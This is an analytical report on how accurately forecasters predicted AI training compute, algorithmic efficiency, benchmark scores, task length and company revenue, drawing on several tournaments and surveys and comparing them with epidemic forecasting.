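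One team correctly noted that the earlier spending trend would have required an experiment costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, when GPT-3 had cost only about $4.6 million. The trend had clearly broken, but that didn't show that costs would stay flat. Participants with higher forecasts gave more weight to competition between rich companies and to the potential revenue from AI products, and their forecasts turned out to be more accurate.

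Discussion may have made the experts less accurate. Their spending forecasts began much higher than the superforecasters' and fell during the tournament, while the superforecasters' rose slightly. The groups converged, but actual spending was above both final medians, so the experts had probably moved away from the correct figure.

The forecasts for later years also imply slow growth. Hadshar calculated yearly growth in spending from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050.

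| | Yearly growth in spending | Time for spending to double |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 7 to 11 years |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 4 to 13 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 34% to 91% | 1 to 2.4 years |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The XPT ranges run from each group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th, and they cover average growth over 26 years. Epoch AI's range is an 80 percent interval based on newer research that the XPT's participants could not have seen. Still, even at the top of the experts' range, training compute would grow by a factor of only 1.6 a year if each dollar bought 1.35 times as much compute each year.

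These differences have large effects on long-term forecasts. Epoch AI built a model of when transformative AI would arrive, defined as AI that makes world output at least 15 percent higher than in any earlier year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs. Hadshar replaced three of those inputs with the XPT's forecasts of spending, spending growth and efficiency, and the median moved to 2052 with the experts' figures and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Of the three inputs, spending growth made the most difference.

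With the XPT superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75 percent. For experts, the figures were 65 and 16 percent. Most of the disagreement about transformative AI must therefore come from something other than these three inputs, such as doubts about whether enough compute would produce it at all.

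Forecasters in the XPT also predicted the lowest price of one GFLOPS, a billion operations per second, from a widely used processor. This is a price for speed, so estimating training costs requires converting it into operations per dollar. A processor that costs 3 cents per GFLOPS and runs at full speed for three years performs about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, ignoring electricity. If it is idle half the time, it performs half as many. Forecasters who agree about chip prices can therefore disagree about the cost of training if they assume different lifespans or levels of use.

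In another post, Hadshar compared the XPT forecasts with those of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who in 2020 modelled when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, more than 16 times the XPT experts' median for 2024. Although the superforecasters made their forecasts two years after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date, some were already wrong by 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

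Cotra also expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. Multiplying that by $1 billion gives a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Neither Metaculus crowd came nearly as close two years later. This is one person's forecast, and errors in its two inputs may have cancelled, but it shows that at least one specialist had expected far more growth than the XPT's expert median suggests.

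Cotra had little confidence in her price forecast. She called it the estimate in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", since she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's technical forecasts. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than before, but a chip released in 2020 suggested that the decline might be speeding up. She settled on forecasting that prices would halve every two and a half years.

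### The AI Progress tournament

Results from Metaculus' AI Progress tournament seem to contradict the finding that crowds underestimated training compute. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear outcomes, and Prieto found that the crowd had overestimated progress in compute and underestimated progress on benchmarks.

To test for bias, he looked at where each outcome fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd was unbiased and well calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile. If they cluster near the top, the crowd's forecasts were too low. He reversed the scale for questions on which a lower number meant faster progress.

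Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias, but this was because errors in different categories cancelled out. The crowd tended to underestimate the 32 benchmark outcomes and overestimate the outcomes of the ten compute questions and the 17 questions about numbers of research papers. It also slightly overestimated the ten economic indicators, but not by a statistically significant amount.

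The crowd often underestimated progress on benchmarks. Its median forecast for the best score in January 2022 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, was 58.9, but the actual best score was 63.3. On several questions, forecasters lowered their expectations as months passed without a new record, and then someone published one after the question had closed. The longer trend would have been a better guide than the recent months without a record.

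There were exceptions. The crowd expected a score of about 1.5 million on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by February 2023, but the record was still 43,791. The question didn't allow forecasts below that record, so forecasters could not have guessed too low.

The crowd expected the number of research papers to keep growing rapidly. It forecast about 9,600 new papers on language processing for the year to January 2022, but the actual number was about 8,100. Its largest error on an economic question was for the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in February 2023. The crowd forecast $1.84 trillion before share prices fell, and the actual value was $1.05 trillion.

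The crowd's overall accuracy was poor. On a log scale where higher is better and a flat distribution scores 0, its forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus' questions about quantities. About 70 percent of its forecasts beat a flat distribution. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that forecasters may have been less careful, despite the prize money.

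Accuracy didn't depend on how long before the outcome a question closed, or on how many people had answered it. Even the smallest crowds had about 25 members, so they would have gained little from more. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far too optimistic. Of the 69 outcomes, 14 fell below its 10th percentile, about twice as many as a well-calibrated forecast would produce.

An earlier set of Metaculus questions about AI had better results, with an average log score of 1.77 on 11 questions about quantities. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. The better results may not be due to the experts, since the questions were different and there were very few of them.

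The results on the ten compute questions make it seem less likely that the bias reflects something about AI. The crowd slightly underestimated the US share of the world's supercomputing on the two questions about it, and its forecasts were too high on the other eight.

| Question | Date | Crowd's median | Outcome | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, petaFLOPS-days | Jan 2022 | 16,200 | 13,500 | 1.2 |
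| Largest training run, petaFLOPS-days | Feb 2023 | 57,300 | 31,700 | 1.8 |
| Fastest supercomputer, exaFLOPS | Nov 2022 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| Top 500 supercomputers together, exaFLOPS | Jun 2021 | 3.17 | 2.80 | 1.1 |
| Top 500 supercomputers together, exaFLOPS | Nov 2021 | 3.95 | 3.04 | 1.3 |
| Top 500 supercomputers together, exaFLOPS | Nov 2022 | 5.42 | 4.86 | 1.1 |
| Graphics-chip performance per dollar | Jun 2021 | 62.9 | 40.8 | 1.5 |
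| Graphics-chip performance per dollar | Jan 2022 | 68.8 | 23.2 | 3.0 |

The two outcomes that surprised the crowd most, and the only ones far outside its expected range, concerned graphics chips. Prieto blames a price spike caused by pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The spike made computing more expensive for ordinary buyers but is little evidence of how much compute AI developers would use.

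Only two of the questions were about training compute. They came from Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021). A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the two outcomes were about 1.2 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both fell between the crowd's 25th and 75th percentiles, so these two modest misses are weak evidence that the crowd habitually overestimates training compute.

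The forecasts also covered different periods. The crowd made its last forecasts for February 2023 in early 2021, soon after GPT-3 had drawn attention to large models, and the question resolved shortly before the release of GPT-4. The Our World in Data tournament covered the years after that, when developers began spending far more. A crowd that expected steady growth throughout could have been too high for the first period and too low for the second.

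The February 2023 forecast may have been too low. The question covered the most compute "ever used", and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 six months earlier. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at the equivalent of about 240,000 petaFLOPS-days. By that estimate, the crowd's median was too low by a factor of four, rather than too high by a factor of 1.8. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the outcome includes models that had been trained but whose compute nobody outside the company could measure.

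### Algorithmic efficiency

Experts' estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency differ so much that forecasters don't have an agreed starting point. (A threefold gain means reaching the same score with a third of the compute.)

| Estimated yearly gain | What it measures | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | The fall in the compute that language models need to predict text equally well, from a curve fitted to many models | 27 times |
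| About 6 times, with a range of 1 to 50 | The fall in the compute needed to reach the same general ability, judged across several benchmarks | 216 times, with a range of 1 to 125,000 |
| 16 to 60 times | Catch-up progress, or how quickly later developers cut the compute needed to match an earlier leading model | About 4,100 to 216,000 times |

The range for the middle estimate includes the possibility of no progress. The effects of better methods and more compute are hard to separate because developers usually improve both at once and many compute figures are estimates.

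Catch-up progress is probably faster because later developers know that a given level of ability is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on stronger models' answers. An estimate of catch-up progress also tends to follow the most efficient new models, while a curve fitted to many models reflects more typical ones. All three estimates could be roughly right about what they measure.

Forecasters need the catch-up rate to estimate when a small company could match today's best model. They can't assume that the developer of the next leading model will gain as much, because it will have no stronger model to copy.

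The XPT used an older and narrower measure. Its forecasters estimated how much training efficiency on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, would have improved since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By May 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. Hadshar converted the forecasts for 2024 and 2030 into yearly rates, which are given here as factors.

| | Yearly gain in efficiency |
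|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Experts | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, first version | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Epoch AI, second version | 2.2 to 5.6 times |

Hadshar's post gives two versions of Epoch AI's range. The experts' range barely overlaps with the first and doesn't overlap with the second. The superforecasters and experts were much closer to each other than to Epoch AI, but part of that gap arises because Epoch AI's range covers both language and image models, while the XPT's question concerned one image task on which researchers may have had little room left to improve.

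Even participants who extended the same trend could get different answers. One team reasoned that a 44-fold gain in seven years implied a further 8.7-fold gain from 2020 to 2024, for a total of 382. But the 44-fold figure dated from May 2019, and extending the trend from that date gives a total of about 900 by the end of 2024.

Other forecasters doubted that anyone would keep measuring efficiency gains. The public table of results had received no new entries, and one team based its low forecasts on the possibility that nobody would do further work on the task. The recorded gain will stay at 44 if researchers stop trying to match AlexNet with less compute, no matter how much more efficient AI training becomes. Another team wrote that stagnation might be as plausible as exponential growth and that "No one seems to know."

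Experts have no consensus on the current rate of gain, so whether a crowd agrees with them depends on which estimate is used for comparison. A crowd that expected a tenfold gain each year would be at more than three times the first of the three recent estimates, inside the range of the second and below the third.

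## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores and task length

Developers publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model, so forecasts of these scores are easier to check than forecasts of training compute. The crowd in the Metaculus AI Progress tournament tended to underestimate benchmark scores. Most forecasts made since 2021 have also been too low, though a few crowds have come close.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

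In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accuracy. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two test video recognition and how well image-recognition systems classify pictures altered to fool them. Between 60 and 70 people forecast what the best scores would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The table shows the first year's results, from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

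| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the crowd's 90 percent intervals. The crowd had expected the best MATH score to pass 50 percent only in 2025, about three years later than it did.

Google published the 50.3 percent MATH score, from its model Minerva, on the day the 2022 question closed. The record until then was about 7 percent, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the crowd's median would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. When scores rise in jumps, the error on one date is weak evidence of whether a crowd is biased.

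The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide their distributions could be, but Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the MATH score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no limit on the distribution. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 percent chance that the best score would be above 50.3 percent even in 2026.

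Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had been surprised by how high the crowd's MATH forecasts were, and someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But no researchers had registered forecasts, so he was relying on informal remarks.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and he later compared them with other forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score rose to 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar to his and slightly better. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again. Its median in July 2022 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already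 give 74.2 percent.

Two crowds forecast the same MMLU score at about the same time, and only one was accurate. A person who had forecast on Hypermind thought its users were less informed and that its charts of current scores probably lowered uninformed forecasters' answers, but nobody tested either explanation.

### An S-curve against the crowd

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so analysts often expect them to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach that limit. In the simplest S-curve, the ratio of right to wrong answers grows by the same factor in each period.

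On MATH, the ratio of right to wrong answers was 6.9/93.1, or 0.074, in August 2021. About ten months later it was 50.3/49.7, or 1.01, which is 13.7 times as high. At the same rate, it would rise by a factor of 13.7^1.2, or about 23, over the next twelve months, reaching about 23 right answers for each wrong one, or a score of 96 percent.

| Method | Forecast for June 2023 | Error |
|---|---|---|
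| S-curve | 96% | 26 points too high |
| Straight line, capped at 100% | 100% | 30 points too high |
| No change | 50.3% | 19 points too low |
| Steinhardt | Slightly above the outcome | Small |

Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts, and both were much more accurate than the S-curve. The S-curve was at a disadvantage, though, because it was fitted to only two points and so extrapolated Minerva's jump as if it were the normal rate of progress. Steinhardt had looked at trends too, but he also listed specific improvements he thought developers would make, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how much each would add. Most of these happened, but he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more text.

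In August 2021, MATH was too new for anyone to have fitted even this curve. One reader of Steinhardt's first post suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year, almost exactly what later happened on MATH. This suggests that a low first score on a new benchmark should have led to a much wider forecast, although the reader admitted to reasoning in hindsight, and one well-chosen example doesn't show that the method would usually work.

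### The XPT's forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts in the XPT each gave in 2022 to four AI outcomes. For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the chances of AI scoring at least as high as it did, since forecasters would give little probability to any exact score. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students.

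| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer on all four outcomes, giving them two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But both groups erred in the same direction, giving each outcome less than a 50% chance.

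Steinhardt thought the experts might have done better simply because they had seen Minerva's result in time. It appeared at about the time participants were submitting their first forecasts. The superforecasters seem to have missed it, since their initial 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55 percent, barely above Minerva's score. The experts' median was 80 percent by the end of the tournament.

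Other relevant news was secret. A commenter on Steinhardt's second post had taken part in both Hypermind and the XPT but skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Other commenters disagreed about whether he should have used what he knew. Forecasters with inside information could make a crowd more accurate, but those most likely to have it are often obliged not to reveal it.

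### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that period, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with much higher scores on two of the benchmarks. The outcomes below are from Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
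|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The crowd's median was closer to the actual score than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, even when we use the scores after o3. On SWE-bench Verified it was only slightly closer, missing by 7.1 points compared with 9.2 for the no-change forecast.

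The FrontierMath forecast was nearly correct because two opposite errors offset each other. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the outcome among people who answered before o3 was announced, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast was 40 percent. It would have been noticeably worse if everyone had answered in December before the announcement, or if everyone had answered in January.

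The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found that many forecasters had based their predictions on how hard the tasks were instead of extending past scores. Many also expected companies to withhold high scores, because strong hacking ability would bring scrutiny. Forecasters expected companies to work hard on SWE-bench Verified, which companies often featured in announcements, and expected scores to climb quickly to about 90 percent. Epoch AI considered these arguments sound and was puzzled that scores had not risen further.

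Some forecasters also gave 80 percent intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of those intervals contained the outcome, so these forecasters weren't badly overconfident. This is weaker evidence than the same number of independent intervals would provide, because everyone answering a question was predicting the same outcome, and one surprise could have made most of them wrong.

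The crowd did less well on OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models. It gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time, though three questions are too few to judge the crowd. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no result. Forecasters also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

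### Why this crowd came closer on benchmarks

Most respondents had some experience with AI, which should have helped them follow the news and judge what developers would try next. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because the XPT's AI experts had more and still underestimated progress.

The survey's respondents also forecast only about a year ahead, while the XPT's participants forecast more than two years ahead. Over a longer period, a small error in the estimated rate of progress grows larger, and developers have more time to find new methods.

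Respondents could also see recent scores. This gave them all the same starting point, unlike forecasters of training compute, who had to guess how much developers were already using. Seeing the scores probably also kept people with little knowledge from giving absurd answers.

None of these conditions guaranteed a good forecast. Hypermind's 2021 crowd was forecasting only about ten months ahead and could see current scores, yet it forecast both MATH and MMLU poorly. The AI Digest's crowd met all three conditions on Cybench, and its forecast was 20 points too low. To separate the causes, an organiser would have to ask people with and without AI experience the same question at several horizons, and show the current score to only half of them.

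Expecting human-level AI early did not by itself make someone's one-year forecasts better. Respondents who expected it by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, and the small difference favoured the later dates. This comparison bears on whether the crowd's belief in rapid progress might explain its success, since people who always expect rapid progress will look accurate in a year when progress is rapid.

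Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting rapid progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 ranked forecasters, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Expecting rapid progress helped them do particularly well on Cybench, but it also led them to overestimate progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

### Company revenue

The crowd was much less accurate about revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of the 80 percent intervals contained the outcome.

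Part of the error came from the survey itself. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI later put the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. We can therefore split the error in two:

- The forecast implied growth by a factor of 16/4.7, or 3.4. From the correct start, that growth would have given $21.8 billion, which is 1.36 times the actual forecast.
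- Revenue really grew by a factor of 30.4/6.4, or 4.75. This is 1.4 times the growth that the crowd expected.

The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, the product of 1.36 and 1.4. On a log scale, the outdated starting figure accounts for almost half of the error, and underestimating growth accounts for the rest. This assumes that people chose a growth rate and applied it to the figure they saw, as many of their written explanations suggest.

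Ajeya Cotra, who had modelled the arrival of transformative AI in 2020, came third in the survey but made the same mistake. In a review of her 2025 forecasts, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. Forecasters who worry that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness would have expected the opposite pattern.

For December 2026, she forecast $110 billion, with a 60 percent chance that the figure would be between $60 billion and $300 billion. She describes this as about a fivefold rise, which would be about $150 billion, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from.

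### Forecasts made since late 2025

Experts' first clear miss on a LEAP benchmark question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the "Hard" problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, already matching the forecast for 2030.

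The result comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. The experts' 14 percent amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the experts answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems.

With so few problems, luck can affect the score substantially. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent on such problems would solve at least five out of 15 about 16 percent of the time. If four equally good models each made an independent attempt, there would be about a 51 percent chance that at least one would solve five or more. The question counts the best result by any model, and the problems change over time, so AI has several chances at a lucky score. A good forecaster should have allowed for this, but a score of 33 percent may still overstate how much the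 models had improved.

LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 75 percent for the top FrontierMath score by the end of 2030, and its public gave 50 percent. Murphy and colleagues report that 23 percent of the experts expected a score of at least 90 percent. The question covers only Tiers 1 to 3, not the harder fourth tier that Epoch AI added in 2025. Both medians look too low, since in January 2026 Cotra already expected a score of about 80 percent on those three tiers by the end of that year.

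#### Task length

LEAP's median forecasts for the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May 2026, with a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 below the superforecasters', with more than seven months left in the year. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few respondents may have seen the result before answering.

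The three groups might have arrived at their answers by extending a simple trend. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours and about 8.4 months of the year remained.

| Assumed doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2026 | Forecast from 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 | 3.4 hours |
| 4 months | 2.1 | 6.4 hours |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians match an extension of the slower trend, which is close to METR's average since 2019. At that rate, AI would have reached 3 hours and 6 minutes only in late November. But other forecasters already expected the faster rate. In March 2026, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, a market on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, implied a median doubling time of just under four months. This comparison is rough because growth at 80 percent success may not match the market's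 measure exactly.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of the longest task that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. The record was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year's end. She allowed for faster growth and chose 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. By then she was working at METR and knew the measurements unusually well. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also says that AI's progress on longer coding tasks had been faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months.

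#### The 2026 survey and other open forecasts

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey in January 2026. The forecasts are for the end of that year, so the final outcomes aren't known yet. One question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

Cotra's median forecast for the index was about 169, almost exactly on trend. The highest score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so another 11 and a half months would add about 15 points. By April, Manifold's market on the same question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, implied a median of about 174, so bettors expected progress to be faster than the trend. The final result will show whether they were more accurate than simple extrapolation.

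Cotra also made forecasts about ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20 percent chance for each of the other five. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes the status of these forecasts on 13 August.

Among the more likely tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It had probably also made a simple visual novel, but it had not clearly organised a child's birthday party or made a coherent four-minute video. Among the less likely tasks, it had arguably produced publishable mathematics, though perhaps not a well-written paper. It had not organised a wedding, matched top players at a complex new game, made a festival-quality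 film, or made a long, high-quality game.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but the number of completed tasks alone suggests that AI was only slightly ahead of her forecast. About three fifths of the period had passed, so at a steady pace AI would have completed three tasks, and it had completed three or four. Cotra also judged her own forecasts, with help from two AI models, and several of the judgments were close.

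### When the outcome is uncertain too

Organisers have to decide which published score counts as the outcome. In 2023, Steinhardt settled his MATH forecasts at 69.6 percent. The paper that reported this score also described a method that added about ten points but used training data that the rules didn't allow. Shortly after the question closed, another paper reported 84.3 percent from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

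A commenter involved in collecting the human scores for MATH said that the rules had excluded calculators since early 2022. Many competition problems become much easier if a computer can try a thousand possible answers. The commenter added that Steinhardt's question on Metaculus might not have included this restriction. If so, some forecasters could reasonably have been predicting a different quantity, and a forecast of 80 percent could be ten points too high or four points too low, depending on whether calculators were allowed.

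Changes to a benchmark's tasks make old forecasts harder to score. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and have since revised about 10 percent of the instructions. Another 10 percent of tasks depend on live websites, which can change. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast scores on the earlier version of OSWorld. A correction made after Epoch AI published its analysis also raised the reported outcome from 66.3 to 72.6 percent, which doubled the crowd's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

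Incomplete tests cause a similar problem. The outcome for RE-Bench was a score of 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible scores on the seven tasks are 1.25, 1.36, 1.48, 1.8, 1.81, 2.51 and 2.53, which average 1.82. Leaving out the two tasks with the highest maximums would lower that average to 1.54, while leaving out the two with the lowest would raise it to 2.03. The five-task score therefore isn't quite the quantity that people forecast. Other leading models might also have scored higher, but nobody had tested them.

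An earlier update, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), had used an even rougher figure for RE-Bench, which AI Digest's staff read off a graph. The effect on Cybench was much smaller. Anthropic had left out one of the 40 tasks, so the outcome was 32 correct out of 39, or about 82 percent. Including the missing task would have given either 80 or 82.5 percent.

On FrontierMath, the starting score and the outcome came from different testers. OpenAI measured the starting score, about 24 percent for o3, and Epoch AI measured the outcome, 40.7 percent. Epoch AI's best result in its own tests of o3 was 18.7 percent, so the gain on its measurements was 22 points. Someone who started from 24 percent and expected a gain of only 16 points would still have forecast 40 percent, almost exactly the outcome.

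Faulty tasks can keep the highest achievable score well below 100 percent. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI cited estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty, but doubted that this explained why scores stopped near 81 percent. In its tests, models had also collectively solved 87 percent of the problems. However, if a sixth of the problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, a model that had never seen the expected answers could hardly score above 83 percent. The forecast of 88 percent would then have been wrong more about the benchmark's quality than about AI.

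Saturation, when systems solve nearly everything on a benchmark, makes it harder to tell good forecasts from bad ones. METR's measure of task length has no upper limit in principle, but METR is limited by the tasks it has. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6, it had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's task length at 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was barely better than the previous record holder if the lower figure is right, and already far beyond Cotra's forecast for December if the upper one is.

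METR could settle a forecast of 100 hours only by adding longer tasks. Those tasks would differ in kind as well as length, since people usually divide a month-long software project into parts that several people work on at once. A team might finish in a week what would take one person a month, so forecasters would also need to know whether METR was counting the team's time or one person's.

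## Whether the conditions that help in epidemics hold for AI

People who forecast weekly flu and COVID-19 counts saw results often, had public data and a roughly familiar pattern of spread, and predicted a quantity whose meaning stayed the same. A crowd also needs its members' errors to be at least partly independent. Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores meet these conditions to different degrees, so the record in epidemics may be a better guide to some of them than to others.

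### How often forecasters see results

The table shows roughly how many outcomes a forecaster could learn from in a year.

| Questions | Outcomes a year |
|---|---|
| Weekly cases and deaths in one country | 104 |
| AI Progress tournament, benchmarks | 8 or 9 |
| AI Digest survey, benchmarks | 5 |
| AI Progress tournament, compute | 2 or 3 |
| XPT, training efficiency on ImageNet | 2 in eight years |

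Suppose one forecaster always says 70 percent and another always says 60 percent for a kind of event that happens 70 percent of the time. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't, so on average it's better by only 0.01. It takes about 320 independent questions for a gap that small to be statistically significant. Getting that many would take about three years at 104 outcomes a year, and at least 16 years at the AI Progress tournament's pace of 15 to 20 a year.

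Three years is an optimistic estimate because each week's cases resemble the previous week's, so the outcomes aren't independent. But Epicast's flu volunteers forecast eleven places at once, which gives them more outcomes to score. Forecasters can't do the same for the largest AI training run, because there is only one at a time.

Forecasters can also practise on other subjects. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a tournament for AI forecasting bots that starts every four months, and a smaller one that runs every two weeks. The spring 2026 season had 297 scored questions on subjects from elections to car deliveries. Forecasters learn general habits from this kind of practice, such as avoiding overconfidence, but they may not learn how fast AI is improving. The XPT's superforecasters had earned their title on other subjects, and they gave the four AI outcomes much lower probabilities than the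 AI experts did.

### What the public can see

Participants in the UK COVID-19 tournament started from a chart of reported cases, and the organisers scored them against the same series. Official counts miss many infections, but the forecasters only had to predict the counts.

Someone forecasting the largest training run has to guess how much compute it uses now. A delay in the data matters more when the quantity grows faster. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a six-month delay in disclosure leaves the latest public figure too low by a factor of about two. A three-day reporting delay has the same effect in an outbreak growing by 26 percent a day. But the health agency soon fills in the missing days, whereas OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute.

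Algorithmic efficiency has no official data series, not even a delayed one, and researchers disagree widely about how much it improves each year. Benchmark scores are the easiest of the three to follow because developers publish them with nearly every new model, but developers see the scores first and choose when to release them.

### Whether growth has a known end

In the simplest model of an epidemic, each infected person initially infects R others. As people recover and become immune, each new case infects fewer others, and growth stops when the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, that happens at two thirds. A forecaster therefore knows that a peak will come and has some idea of its size. The date of the peak is much harder to predict, as forecasters found with the UK's July 2021 peak. The pattern is most dependable for a disease like flu that returns every winter.

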